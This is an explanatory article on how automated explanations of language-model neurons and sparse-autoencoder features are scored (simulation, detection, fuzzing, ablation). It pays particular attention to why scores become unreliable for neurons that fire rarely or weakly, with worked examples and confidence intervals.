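# Scoring explanations of neurons without ground truth, and why scores fail for neurons that fire rarely or weakly

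## What a neuron explanation claims, and why there is no answer key

A language model is a neural network that takes in text as a string of tokens (words and word fragments) and computes a probability for each possible next token. The computation runs through a series of layers, each containing thousands of neurons. A neuron outputs a single number, called its activation, for each token or, in an image model, for each input. When the activation is high, researchers say that the neuron fires. GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 307,200 neurons.

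There are too many neurons for people to explain by hand. In May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues used GPT-4 instead, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. GPT-4 read passages on which a neuron fired and wrote a short explanation of what made it fire. A score then measured how well the explanation predicted the neuron's activations. OpenAI reported that over 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8, where 1 is perfect prediction, and that the vast majority scored poorly. It is much less clear what a poor score means.

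Single neurons tend to fire in seemingly unrelated contexts, so researchers also train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that represents a layer's activity as a combination of many more units, only a few of them active at once. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, allowed 32 active units at a time in the autoencoders they tested. Each learned unit, called an SAE feature, outputs one number per token, as a neuron does, and researchers explain and score it in the same way. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, treat both neurons and SAE features as functions that take an input and return a number.

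### What the text asserts

Suppose the explanation of a neuron is "fires on words for pets". Read strictly, this is a claim about every possible input. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) defines it formally. An explanation E picks out a set of strings, and E is true of a neuron if, for every input q, the activation a(q) is above zero exactly when q belongs to that set. So the pets explanation is false if the neuron doesn't fire on "hamster", or if it does fire on "sofa".

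Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate both failures with an imaginary neuron and six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron fires only on the dogs and the cat. The explanation "dog" is too narrow because it misses the cat, and "animal" is too broad because it also includes the bear, the monkey and the flamingo. "Pet" covers the three pictures that make the neuron fire and none of the others.

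Explanations are rarely exactly right, even those with high scores. Huang and colleagues tested one neuron whose explanation was "days of the week". The neuron fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another, and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence that names no day. The wording of an explanation can also be ambiguous. For example, "years between 2000 and 2003" may or may not include 2000 and 2003. Huang and colleagues decide that it does, and remark that explanations often need to be explained themselves.

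The strict reading also ignores the size of the activation, which the usual score takes into account. A simulator, a model that is given only the explanation and the text, predicts the neuron's activation on each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. On this looser reading, an explanation approximates the function from inputs to activations in words that people can understand, and it can be more or less accurate without being simply true or false.

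### What activates a neuron, and what the neuron does

All of this concerns which texts make the neuron fire. The neuron also affects the model's output, because later layers use its activation in their own computations, so changing the activation can change what the model writes. The layers up to the neuron compute its activation z from a text x, and the remaining layers compute the output from z and the activations of all the other neurons. An input explanation describes how z depends on x, and an output explanation describes how the output depends on z.

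OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. It might signal that the next word should begin with a capital letter, or it might add one to a running count of sentences. The explanation "fires on full stops" is correct in either case, so it does not help decide between them.

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that fires mainly on competitive business and financial sentences. Amplifying it turned the model's output towards war. The two behaviours make sense together in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", but an explainer given only the activating passages has no way to find the effect on output. Some features are easy to describe only by their effect on output. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports one that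 makes the model produce words related to reputation and has no simple description in terms of inputs.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared input-based and output-based descriptions of 100 SAE features from Gemma-2, an open model from Google. An explainer wrote one description from the passages that activate the feature most and the other from the vocabulary that the feature promotes in the output. The two descriptions were similar for 41 features. For 23, they covered different aspects that combined into a fuller account, and for another 23, the output description was a more general version of the input description. The remaining 13 pairs had no clear relation. The comparison included only descriptions that had passed tests on inputs and outputs, so explainer errors probably don't account for all the mismatches. The tests were lenient, though. On the input side, a description passed if five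 sentences written to fit it produced a higher average activation than five neutral ones.

The usual scores measure only how well an explanation describes the inputs that activate a neuron. When Huang and colleagues intervened on neurons whose explanations had scored at least 0.8, they found little or no evidence that the neurons played the causal role the explanations suggested. An explanation may therefore be right about what activates a neuron without helping to predict what happens when the neuron is switched off.

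### Why nobody has the correct descriptions

An answer key, or ground truth, would pair each neuron with an independently known correct description. A few neurons have one. For example, the last layer of an image classifier has one neuron per label, and its designers train the "flamingo" neuron to respond to flamingos. But what a hidden neuron, one in the middle of the model, responds to is a by-product of adjusting all the model's weights together to improve its predictions. Nobody decides it in advance, so there is no specification to check an explanation against.

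Because neurons are by-products of training, a neuron need not represent a single concept. AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons* describes a polysemantic image neuron, one that fires on cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, which have nothing apparent in common. One proposed cause is superposition, in which the network represents more features than its layers have dimensions, so features have to share neurons. It is unclear what the correct short description of such a neuron would be. "Cats" misses the cars. "Cats or car fronts" is accurate, but adding alternatives in this way can turn an explanation into a list.

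The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that GPT-4 found short explanations capturing more than half of the variance in activation for only 5,203 of GPT-2's 307,000 neurons (under 2%). That count doesn't distinguish neurons that no short text could describe from neurons that GPT-4 described badly. The low count is partly due to asking for one description in a single pass. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) sort a neuron's activations into groups by meaning and refine the explanation against the neuron's actual activations. The resulting explanations correlate better with the activations than single-pass ones do.

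Even a neuron with one coherent pattern may resist a short text. OpenAI allows for concepts that humans do not understand or have no words for. Oikarinen and colleagues mention specific graphical patterns, and they reject evaluations that measure how close an explanation comes to a "correct" text, because they doubt that a single correct text exists for many real neurons. Paulo and Belrose go further and question whether an interpretable feature must have a meaning that anyone can state briefly. They ran a test with no explanations in it. A person saw five short passages, four that activated an SAE feature and one that did not, and had to pick out the intruder. Across 56 features the human accuracy was 65%, where guessing would give 20%. The humans were Paulo and Belrose themselves, so the sample of judges is tiny. Still, they could often recognise a pattern that nobody had put into words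 for them. (Whether someone could have done so is another question, and the test does not settle it.)

Labels written by people are not a reliable answer key, because people usually write them from the same evidence that the explainer had. MILAN, an evaluation that Oikarinen and colleagues discuss, treated crowd workers' descriptions of each neuron's most highly activating images as correct. A worker who sees a page of sentences containing "Wednesday" may well write "days of the week", just as GPT-4 did, but both would be guessing from the same sample. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) found that even expert explanations of circuits (groups of model components that carry out a task together) can be subjective or incomplete.

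An input explanation also depends on the probing dataset, the fixed collection of inputs on which researchers record activations. If that dataset contains only recipes, it can't show that a neuron responds to chess notation. Oikarinen and colleagues cite a 2021 finding by Bolukbasi and colleagues about BERT, an earlier language model. Some of its neurons looked interpretable from their most activating passages in one dataset but seemed to do something completely different in another. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute this partly to looking only at top activations, which would be a fault in the method as well as in the dataset.

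### What a low score can mean

Without an answer key, an explanation can only be judged by its predictions. Its score is a single number for how well it predicts the neuron's activity on a given set of inputs, so the same explanation can score differently on different inputs. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026), one scoring model gave 44 of 49 SAE features a higher score on stored snippets than on stretches of ordinary text, although the two sets also differed in length and composition. OpenAI similarly warned about its own results that even a high-scoring explanation could do very poorly on texts unlike those in the test, since it only describes a correlation.

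A low score has three possible causes: a bad explanation, a neuron that has no short description, or a failed measurement.

*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of the causes. One feature's description was so broad that it fitted many passages on which the feature was not especially active. That is a bad explanation, and someone could write a better one. Another feature's description caught its main concept, but the feature also fired strongly on unrelated material. A rewrite might help by naming the other concepts, if there are few enough to name.

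Puri and colleagues discuss a feature that fires on the expression "under someone's belt", which an explainer had described simply as "belt". When they asked a language model to write new sentences from that description, the sentences did not activate the feature well, so the description scored low on that measure. It scored high on two other measures that used passages from natural text, presumably because the passages that activate the feature do contain the word "belt". Whether the description counts as good therefore depends on where the test sentences came from, and someone who ran only the natural-text measures would have judged it a success.

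A low score alone doesn't identify its cause, but researchers can vary one factor at a time. OpenAI found that scores rose when GPT-4 thought up possible counterexamples and revised its explanations after seeing the neuron's activations on them. Scores also rose with more capable explainers, and humans still wrote better explanations than GPT-4. Some of the original low scores were therefore due to poor explanations. It is harder to conclude that a neuron has no short description, because even if its score stays low after ten rewrites, there may be one that nobody has found. Paulo and Belrose's main complaint about explanation-based scores is that they mix how well the explainer did with how interpretable the feature was to begin with. Both conclusions also assume that the measurement works, and this assumption is most doubtful for neurons with little activity.

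### Rare, weak and dead

A "low-activation neuron" can be one that fires rarely or one that fires weakly. A neuron fires rarely if its activation is above a stated threshold on only a small share of tokens or inputs. This share is called its firing rate. A neuron fires weakly if its activations are small when they occur. For example, a neuron that responds at full strength to the name of one obscure programming language, perhaps once in a million tokens, fires rarely but strongly, and the scorer runs short of examples. A neuron with a small positive activation on a third of all tokens fires often but weakly. The scorer then has plenty of examples, but it is hard to see what they have in common.

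The firing threshold needs to be stated because units behave differently. An SAE feature outputs exactly zero on most tokens, so zero is a natural threshold. An ordinary neuron in GPT-2 outputs some small number, often a negative one, on nearly every token. A common solution is to count a fixed top fraction of each neuron's activations as firing, for instance the top 5%. Oikarinen and colleagues do this for measures that need a yes-or-no value. The convention is reasonable, but it gives every neuron the same firing rate, so it can't show which neurons fire rarely. "Weak" also needs a point of comparison, either the other neurons in the layer or the neuron's own maximum. Even a neuron that is strong compared with the rest of its layer has some activations that are weak relative to its own maximum.

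A dead neuron is one with no recorded activation. Neuronpedia, a public website that stores activations and explanations, has a page for neuron 2991 in layer 0 of GPT-2 small, the smallest GPT-2 model, but lists no known activations for it. The page still includes an explanation, in which GPT-4 Turbo wrote that there was not enough information because all the activation values were zero. That is sensible, but it describes the record and predicts nothing about any input. The page shows no score. A correlation score would be undefined, because the formula divides by the standard deviation of the real activations, which is zero when they are all zero. If software reports a score of 0 instead, the explanation appears to have failed even though there was no evidence to test it against.

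Whether a feature counts as "dead" also depends on the dataset. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 SAE features from Gemma-2 2B that Neuronpedia's data marked as dead, and built prompts from what each feature promotes in the output. The prompts activated 62% of the features from the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds, and 9.1% of those from the MLP layers, which contain the ordinary neurons. Sentences that a language model wrote to fit the descriptions accounted for only 12% of these activated features. For 73% of them, a two-token prompt was enough, consisting of the marker that opens a text and one other token. A feature that fires on such a prompt is not dead, but so short a prompt gives an explainer very little information.

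## How an explanation is scored, step by step

Most current scores are based on the procedure that Bills and colleagues published in 2023. They used GPT-4 as both explainer and simulator, and GPT-2 XL as the subject model, the one that contains the neurons.

### From activations to an explanation

The first step is to record the neuron's activations on a large body of text. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, describe the original set-up. It used 60,000 random passages from the subject model's training data, each 64 tokens long, or 3.84 million tokens in all. For each neuron, the explainer received the five passages with the highest activations on a single token. (A summary by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, gives 50,000 passages and the top 20 instead. Two other accounts, *Linear Explanations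 for Individual Neurons* (2024) and *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), agree with Lee and colleagues on five.)

The explainer receives activations converted to whole numbers from 0 to 10, not the raw values. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes this conversion, in which negative activations become 0 and the neuron's maximum becomes 10. If a neuron's highest activation is 4, an activation of 2 becomes 5. An activation that is tiny relative to the maximum becomes 0, so the explainer can't distinguish it from no activation.

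The prompt lists every token with its number beside it, one pair per line. Lee and colleagues found that such a prompt averaged 2,338 tokens, including worked examples, and that the numbers made the text hard to follow. Showing the plain passage followed by a list of its most activating tokens cut the prompt to 959 tokens. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, the average simulation score rose from 0.17 to 0.21, but with GPT-4 it stayed at 0.17. The prompt's layout can therefore lower the score when the explainer is a weaker model.

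Bills and colleagues used five top passages because these gave the best scores. According to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI*, adding more passages did not help much, and including tokens with lower activations made the scores worse. In July 2024 EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, reported an apparently opposite result for SAE features from GPT-2. Explanations written from the top examples alone did worse than those written from examples across the whole range of activations.

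The two results need not conflict, because the two groups scored explanations on different passages. OpenAI's test set had many top activations, while EleutherAI drew its test examples from each tenth of the activation range. In both cases, an explanation scored best when the explainer had seen the kind of passage used in the test.

### Simulation and correlation

The simulator then reads the explanation and a passage that the explainer has not seen, and predicts a number from 0 to 10 for each token. In the original procedure, this prediction is an average of the possible numbers, weighted by the probability that the simulator assigns to each. For example, if the simulator assigns a probability of 0.7 to 0 and 0.3 to 10, the prediction is 3. This requires access to the model's token probabilities. The GPT-4 interface did not provide them when Lee and colleagues repeated the procedure, so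 they used a version of GPT-3.5 as the simulator. Other procedures don't use these probabilities. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), for example, prompts Gemini Flash, a small Google model, to write a list of numbers between 0 and 10.

The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the real activations $a_t$ and the simulated activations $\hat a_t$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2}\ \sqrt{\sum_t (\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

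Here $t$ indexes the tokens, and a bar marks an average. The numerator is large when real and simulated activations rise above their averages on the same tokens. The denominator keeps the score between −1 and 1. A score of 0 means no linear relation, and a score of 0.8 means a straight line fitted to the simulated activations accounts for 64% of the variance in the real ones.

Suppose a passage has eight tokens, and the neuron's real activations are 0, 0, 10, 0, 0, 5, 0, 0. The simulator predicts 0, 0, 10, 0, 0, 0, 5, 0, so it gets the strong activation right but places the weaker one a token too late. Both lists average 1.875. The numerator is 71.875 and the denominator is 96.875, which gives r ≈ 0.74.

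Now suppose the simulator misses the weaker firing and predicts 0, 0, 10, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0. The score rises to 0.88. If it predicts only the weaker firing, the score is 0.34. Correlation depends mostly on the largest activations, and a simulator can score higher by missing a weak firing than by placing it slightly wrong.

Halving every simulated value leaves r unchanged, because the factor of one half appears in both the numerator and the denominator. Adding a constant to every value makes no difference either. The original procedure also includes a calibration step, which fits a straight line to convert the simulator's 0-to-10 predictions into the neuron's own units. As Chen points out, this cannot change the correlation as long as the line slopes upwards. Someone who only wants the simulation score can skip it. (As with a dead neuron, there is no score if the simulator predicts the same value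 for every token, which can happen when an explanation fits nothing in the test passages.)

The sum in the formula runs over the tokens of all the test passages together. Chen notes that OpenAI's released code pools them this way. A simulator can therefore get part of its score by telling active passages from silent ones, even if it cannot predict which token in a passage makes the neuron fire. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) studies models that read both images and text. For neurons that respond to both, it averages two separate correlations, one on the image tokens and one on the text tokens, instead of pooling all the tokens.

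Calibration does matter for a more demanding test called ablation scoring. Here the researchers replace the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones, let the subject model carry on, and measure how much its predictions for the next token change. Atkinson and Feucht give the formula:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x[\mathrm{AvgJSD}(m(x, n = s(x))\ \|\ m(x))]}{\mathbb{E}_x[\mathrm{AvgJSD}(m(x, n = \mu)\ \|\ m(x))]}$$

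In this formula, $m(x)$ is the model's normal output on text $x$, $s(x)$ is the list of simulated activations for neuron $n$, and $\mu$ is the neuron's average activation. AvgJSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, averaged over the tokens. The score is 1 if the simulated activations leave the output unchanged, and 0 if they change it as much as using $\mu$ does. Because the simulated activations go back into the model, they have to be the right size as well as on the right tokens.

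Atkinson and Feucht call ablation scoring the gold standard, but it takes a lot of compute. Bills and colleagues mostly used correlation, after finding that it agreed reasonably well with the ablation score. They also checked that people preferred the explanations with higher scores, because GPT-4 might have been writing explanations that only another copy of GPT-4 could use.

### Random passages and top passages

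The score also depends on where the test passages come from. Random passages are the obvious choice because an explanation is supposed to hold for ordinary text. One version of the original test used five random passages, 320 tokens in total.

Most neurons seldom activate, so a small random sample often contains little or no activity to correlate with the predicted activations. If a neuron fires on one token in 10,000, and its firings are independent of one another, about 97% of 300-token samples will contain no activity.

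The usual remedy is top-and-random sampling, which scores the explanation on a mixture of the passages that activate the neuron most strongly and passages drawn at random. Zhang and Wang report that the original mixture had five of each, or 640 tokens in total. The top passages ensure that there is some activity to predict, and the random ones lower the score of an explanation broad enough to fit any text. Atkinson and Feucht give another reason to include the top passages. A polysemantic neuron may have no simple explanation that holds on random text, but testing on its top activations can still show whether the method would work on cleaner units.

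Top-and-random sampling also takes little computation. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes it as a way to reduce the variance of the score without simulating hundreds of passages for each feature, though with a bias towards the strongest activations. The scores in the original paper were higher on the mixture than on random passages alone. A score is therefore hard to interpret unless its author says which of the two samples it comes from.

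### What the first scores looked like

Only about one in 300 neurons in GPT-2 XL scored at least 0.8. OpenAI takes such a score to mean that the explanation accounts for most of the neuron's "top-activating behavior", which is a narrower claim than accounting for most of what the neuron does. Huang and colleagues later tested the best 0.6% of the explanations as yes-or-no predictions. The neuron fired in about two thirds of the cases where the explanation said it would (a precision of 0.64), and the explanation covered half of the neuron's firings (a recall of 0.50).

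The 1,000 best neurons scored between 0.83 and 0.98. Lee and colleagues found most of them in the first few of the model's 48 layers, with a spike in the second. Scores fell with depth, and by layer 10 the average on the top-and-random sample was only 0.147. Lee and colleagues also scored new GPT-4 explanations of ten random neurons from each layer, and these averaged 0.12, though with a different simulator. Both averages are very low correlations, since a correlation of 0.147 accounts for about 2% of the variance.

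Scores were also lower for larger subject models. OpenAI suggested that later layers may be harder to explain.

Explaining single neurons was part of the problem. Bills and colleagues also searched for directions, which are weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer. They started from a random direction, had GPT-4 explain it, adjusted the weights to raise the correlation with the simulated activations, and repeated the process. According to Atkinson and Feucht, the resulting directions in layer 10 scored 0.718 on average, higher than about 98.5% of the original neurons. Some of that gain comes from the search selecting directions for their scores. Still, the result shows that a layer whose neurons score very poorly can contain other units that GPT-4 can describe.

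The published activations contain a small error. In August 2023 the team reported that it had run the GPT-2 models with an optimised version of GELU, the function that turns a neuron's input into its activation, instead of the version used in training. The notice is preserved in a copy of the project's notes on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. For GPT-2 small, half of the activations were off by more than 0.009, and one in ten by more than 0.025. An error of 0.025 hardly matters for a neuron whose activation peaks at 5, but it is a quarter of the peak for a neuron that only reaches 0.1. Anyone reusing these data to study weak neurons should recompute the activations.

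### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation requires predicting an activation for every token, even though an SAE feature is inactive on nearly all of them. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* proposes judging an explanation by how well it separates activating passages from non-activating ones. For features this sparse, correctly predicting only when the feature is active, and guessing its average strength at those points, could already capture most of the variance.

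In detection, a scorer reads the explanation and a few unmarked passages, then predicts which passages activate the feature. In one of the paper's examples, the explanation is "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position". The scorer should accept a sentence about the tight end Rob Gronkowski and reject one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*.

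In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the scorer classifies the marked tokens as fitting the explanation or not. With the same explanation, the scorer should accept marks around "tight end" but reject a mark around the word "about", even in a sentence about football coaches.

For detection, EleutherAI divides a feature's activations into ten bands from weakest to strongest, draws five passages from each band, and adds 20 random passages on which the feature does not activate. The scorer receives the passages five at a time in random order. For fuzzing, EleutherAI draws seven activating passages from each band, marks the true activating tokens in five, and marks other tokens in the remaining two. The strongest band therefore supplies only a tenth of the activating passages, whereas in a top-and-random sample the only passages guaranteed to activate the feature are those with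 the strongest activations.

Both tests use balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of true cases that the scorer accepts and the share of false cases that it rejects. In the detection test, a scorer that accepts every passage would be right on 50 of 70, or 71%, but its balanced accuracy would be (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, the same as for guessing. Chance level is 0.5 for detection and fuzzing but 0 for simulation, so a score of 0.6 is much less impressive on the first two.

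The main attraction of these scores is their price. EleutherAI measured what it costs to score one feature on five passages, using Llama-3 70b for the timings and July 2024 prices for the cost:

| | Simulation | Detection or fuzzing |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the prompt | 24,075 | 778 |
| Tokens in the answer | 1,598 | 12 |
| Running time | 74 seconds | 4.3 seconds |
| Cost per million features, GPT-4o mini | $4,700 | $125 |
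| Cost per million features, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $96,000 | $2,540 |

The simulation time is somewhat inflated because EleutherAI ran it with a slow tool that forces the model to answer in a valid format, but the gap in token counts is much the same. The prices are for only five passages per feature. Using the full set of 70 would cost about 14 times as much, or around $1,750 per million features with GPT-4o mini, which is still less than half the price of simulating five passages.

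### What detection and fuzzing can miss

Detection does not check where in a passage the feature fires. In the eight-token example above, all three simulated lists would count as the same correct answer, "yes, this passage activates the neuron". The explanation "sentences about American football" could do well on detection even if the feature fires only on "tight end".

Fuzzing does check the location, but it can give a high score to an explanation that names the right tokens and omits the context they need. EleutherAI's example is a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". If the explanation is only "the word 'stop'", it fits every correctly marked passage, and a randomly placed false mark will almost never fall on another "stop". Detection could expose the mistake with a passage such as "the bus stop", where the feature does not fire, but few of the 20 random passages will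 contain the word. EleutherAI acknowledges that random counterexamples are a weak test of precision, and says that simulation has the same problem.

The scorer can also make the score misleading. When EleutherAI looked at individual features, it found that the scorer could recognise correctly marked passages but "utterly fails" on wrongly marked ones. A low fuzzing score may then reflect a scorer that labels too many passages as correctly marked, and a better explanation would not help much. A scorer may also do well without using the explanation, by picking up cues in how the passages were selected and marked.

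Neither test involves predicting how strongly a feature fires. A passage from the weakest band counts as much as one from the strongest, which makes these scores more sensitive than simulation to weak activations. The whole pipeline handles patterns that span long texts poorly, because the explainer in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* received passages of only 32 tokens.

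EleutherAI found a correlation of 0.61 between simulation scores and the average of detection and fuzzing scores. The methods broadly agree, but they can rank individual features quite differently, so switching scoring methods can reorder a list of "well-explained" features even when the explanations stay the same.

### Scores in use in 2025 and 2026

Much of the recent work on SAE features uses yes-or-no tests, but some papers still use simulation. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* uses it as one of four scores, and *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* relies on it for neurons that respond to images.

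SAEBench, a collection of tests for comparing sparse autoencoders, uses a form of detection. A language model writes a description from some examples and then predicts which of a new set of sequences activate the feature. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, used this score on 1,000 features from each of 90 autoencoders. They give it as

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}[\hat y_m = y_m],$$

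where $M$ is the number of sequences, $y_m$ is 1 if the feature activates on sequence $m$ and 0 if it does not, and $\hat y_m$ is the model's prediction. This is the plain share of correct answers, so it depends on the mix of sequences. If 80 of 100 sequences are silent, a model that always answers "no" scores 0.8. The same answers would earn 0.5 under balanced accuracy.

Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz* score uses balanced accuracy. The site takes ten passages from each of ten activation bands and adds 100 passages on which the feature is silent, with random tokens marked in the same proportion. EleutherAI's original test instead put the false marks in passages where the feature was active. On Neuronpedia, a scorer can often reject a false case from the passage's topic without looking closely at the marked tokens, which makes the test somewhat closer to detection than the original fuzzing test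 was.

Neuronpedia still offers OpenAI's 2023 explainer as *oai_token-act-pair*, with changes by Johnny Lin that add newer models and context lengths. The dead neuron 2991 has an explanation on the site but no score. A feature with 30 recorded firings has enough activity to produce a score, but it cannot supply the 100 different activating passages that the fuzzing test requires.

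## Neurons that rarely fire: how few examples make a score uncertain

If a neuron fires on only three tokens in a test set of 10,000, there are only three chances to check whether the explanation covers what makes it fire. The other 9,997 tokens can show that the explanation is too broad, if it fits many of them, but they can't reveal a kind of firing that it misses. The sample size for finding such misses is the number of firings, and adding text on which the neuron doesn't fire does not increase it.

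### When the test text contains no firing, or only one

If a neuron fires on each token independently with probability $p$, the chance that the 320 tokens of OpenAI's random-passage test include at least one firing is $1-(1-p)^{320}$.

| Firing rate | Average number of firings in 320 tokens | Chance of at least one | Tokens needed for a 95% chance of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3.2 | 96% | 300 |
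| 1 in 1,000 | 0.32 | 27% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.032 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0032 | 0.3% | 300,000 |

Real firings tend to cluster. A neuron that responds to the name of a programming language may fire 40 times in one tutorial and then not fire again for a million tokens. At the same firing rate, clustering makes a sample with no firings more likely than the table shows. Forty firings from one tutorial also provide much less evidence than 40 from different documents, so counting documents is safer than counting firings.

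Low firing rates are common among SAE features. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* gives figures for an SAE with 131,000 features per layer, trained on Google's Gemma 2 9b. Over 10 million tokens of web text, 30% of the features fired no more than 200 times, or at most once per 50,000 tokens on average. Half of those never fired. On the Pile, a text collection closer to the SAE's training data, only 15% fired fewer than 200 times and 1% never fired. Many of the rarest features were therefore rare only in the web text.

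An average firing rate can hide this. The autoencoder that *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* trained on the model Apertus-8B keeps 160 of its 65,536 features active per token, so the average rate is 0.24%. Each text collection in that study had 320,000 tokens, enough for about 780 firings per feature if the activity were spread evenly. Yet the researchers had to sample 2,000 features to find about 250 that they could count as active. Most of the activity evidently comes from a minority of features. (Some of the others may fire weakly and not rarely, because a feature counted as active only if its highest activation exceeded 100.)

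If a neuron never fires on the test text, its simulation score is undefined, as it is for a dead neuron. Recording the score as 0 makes the explanation look like a failure, and dropping the neuron changes which neurons the average score covers.

When a neuron fires only once, the score is defined, but a one-token difference in the simulator's predictions can change it greatly. Suppose a neuron fires on one of 320 tokens. If the simulator predicts 10 on that token and 0 everywhere else, the correlation is 1. If it also predicts 10 on one other token, the correlation drops to 0.71. If it predicts 10 only on the next token, the correlation is −0.003. The simulator could make any of these three predictions from the same explanation.

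Top-and-random sampling makes it less likely that the neuron never fires in the test. But a rarely firing neuron still usually doesn't fire in the random half, so the score depends on how well the simulator predicts its activations on the few top passages. The explainer also needs top passages.

### Sharing a few firings between the explainer and the scorer

Oikarinen and colleagues recommend scoring an explanation on different inputs from those used to write it. Otherwise an explainer could score well by listing the words it had seen. A neuron with thousands of firings provides enough examples for both uses, but when a neuron rarely fires, every passage used to write the explanation leaves one fewer for scoring.

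In *SAEBench* (2025), the scoring set for each feature has two of the sequences that activate it most, two sampled with a preference for higher activations and ten random ones. According to Wang and colleagues, the pipeline gets the first two by collecting the 12 strongest separate peaks of activation, giving ten to the explainer and keeping the other two.

Suppose a neuron has exactly 12 active passages and the pipeline splits them this way, leaving two for scoring. If the scorer accepts both, the estimated recall, the share of the neuron's firings that the explanation covers, is 1. But if the true recall were 0.16, the scorer would still accept both passages about 2.5% of the time, because 0.16 squared is about 0.025. The lower end of the usual 95% confidence interval is therefore about 0.16. In general, when the scorer accepts all $n$ passages, the lower end is $0.025^{1/n}$.

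| Active test passages accepted | Estimated recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 1.0 | 0.16 to 1 |
| 1 of 2 | 0.5 | 0.01 to 0.99 |
| 10 of 10 | 1.0 | 0.69 to 1 |
| 8 of 10 | 0.8 | 0.44 to 0.97 |
| 50 of 50 | 1.0 | 0.93 to 1 |
| 40 of 50 | 0.8 | 0.66 to 0.90 |

With two test passages, almost no result rules anything out. The intervals are also valid only if the test passages are a random sample of the neuron's firings. If they are its strongest firings, the intervals apply only to recall for strong firings.

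Changing the split does not help much. With six passages for explaining and six for testing, a perfect result raises the lower end to 0.54, but the explainer has fewer examples to work from. Another option is to rotate the passages, writing an explanation from ten, testing it on the other two, and repeating until every passage has been in the test once. This gives 12 test results, but they are spread across six different explanations. Together they measure how well the explainer tends to do on this neuron, but they provide much less evidence about the particular explanation you want to publish.

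Some pipelines need far more than 12 passages. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* gave its explainer 40 activating examples and, in its main experiments, scored each explanation on 100 activating and 100 silent ones. A feature that fires once in a million tokens would supply about ten activating examples in ten million tokens of text, so collecting all 140 would take around 140 million tokens.

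Requiring even ten activating examples per feature can exclude many features. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, this requirement reduced the number of usable Apertus-8B features from 264 to 130. Without it, some explanations were written from fewer than ten examples. According to Zhang and Wang, the original OpenAI procedure also gave GPT-4 a list of only the non-zero activations for neurons active on less than 20% of tokens. This makes the firings easier to find in the prompt but does not add any new ones.

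Ten examples may be too few even for features with many examples available. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* drew ten passages at random from each feature's 100 most activating ones, wrote and scored an explanation, and repeated this five times per feature. For simulation scoring, the intraclass correlation (ICC), which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from consistent differences between features, was −0.02 for one model and −0.05 for the other, so a feature's score on one draw was practically useless for predicting its score on the next. Since each draw also produced a new explanation, the result doesn't show how much of the instability came from the scoring alone.

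### How wide the uncertainty is for different measures

The intervals above apply to recall. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, work out comparable bounds for five measures. They treat an explanation as a concept that is present or absent in each input, and they ask how far a measure computed on the probing dataset can be from its true value over all inputs of the same kind. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the difference is no more than

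$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

where $m$ is an effective sample size. For 95% confidence, $\delta$ is 0.05. The five measures differ only in $m$:

| Measure | Meaning | Effective sample size $m$ |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of inputs on which the neuron and the explanation agree | All inputs |
| AUROC | Chance that an input with the concept has a higher activation than one without it | All inputs × $\rho(1-\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the share with the concept |
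| IoU | Among inputs where the neuron fires or the concept is present, the share where both are true | Inputs where either is true |
| Recall | Share of the neuron's firings that the explanation covers | Inputs on which the neuron fires |
| Precision | Share of inputs fitting the explanation on which the neuron fires | Inputs that fit the explanation |

AUROC stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and the AUROC is 1 when every input with the concept has a higher activation than every input without it. IoU stands for intersection over union.

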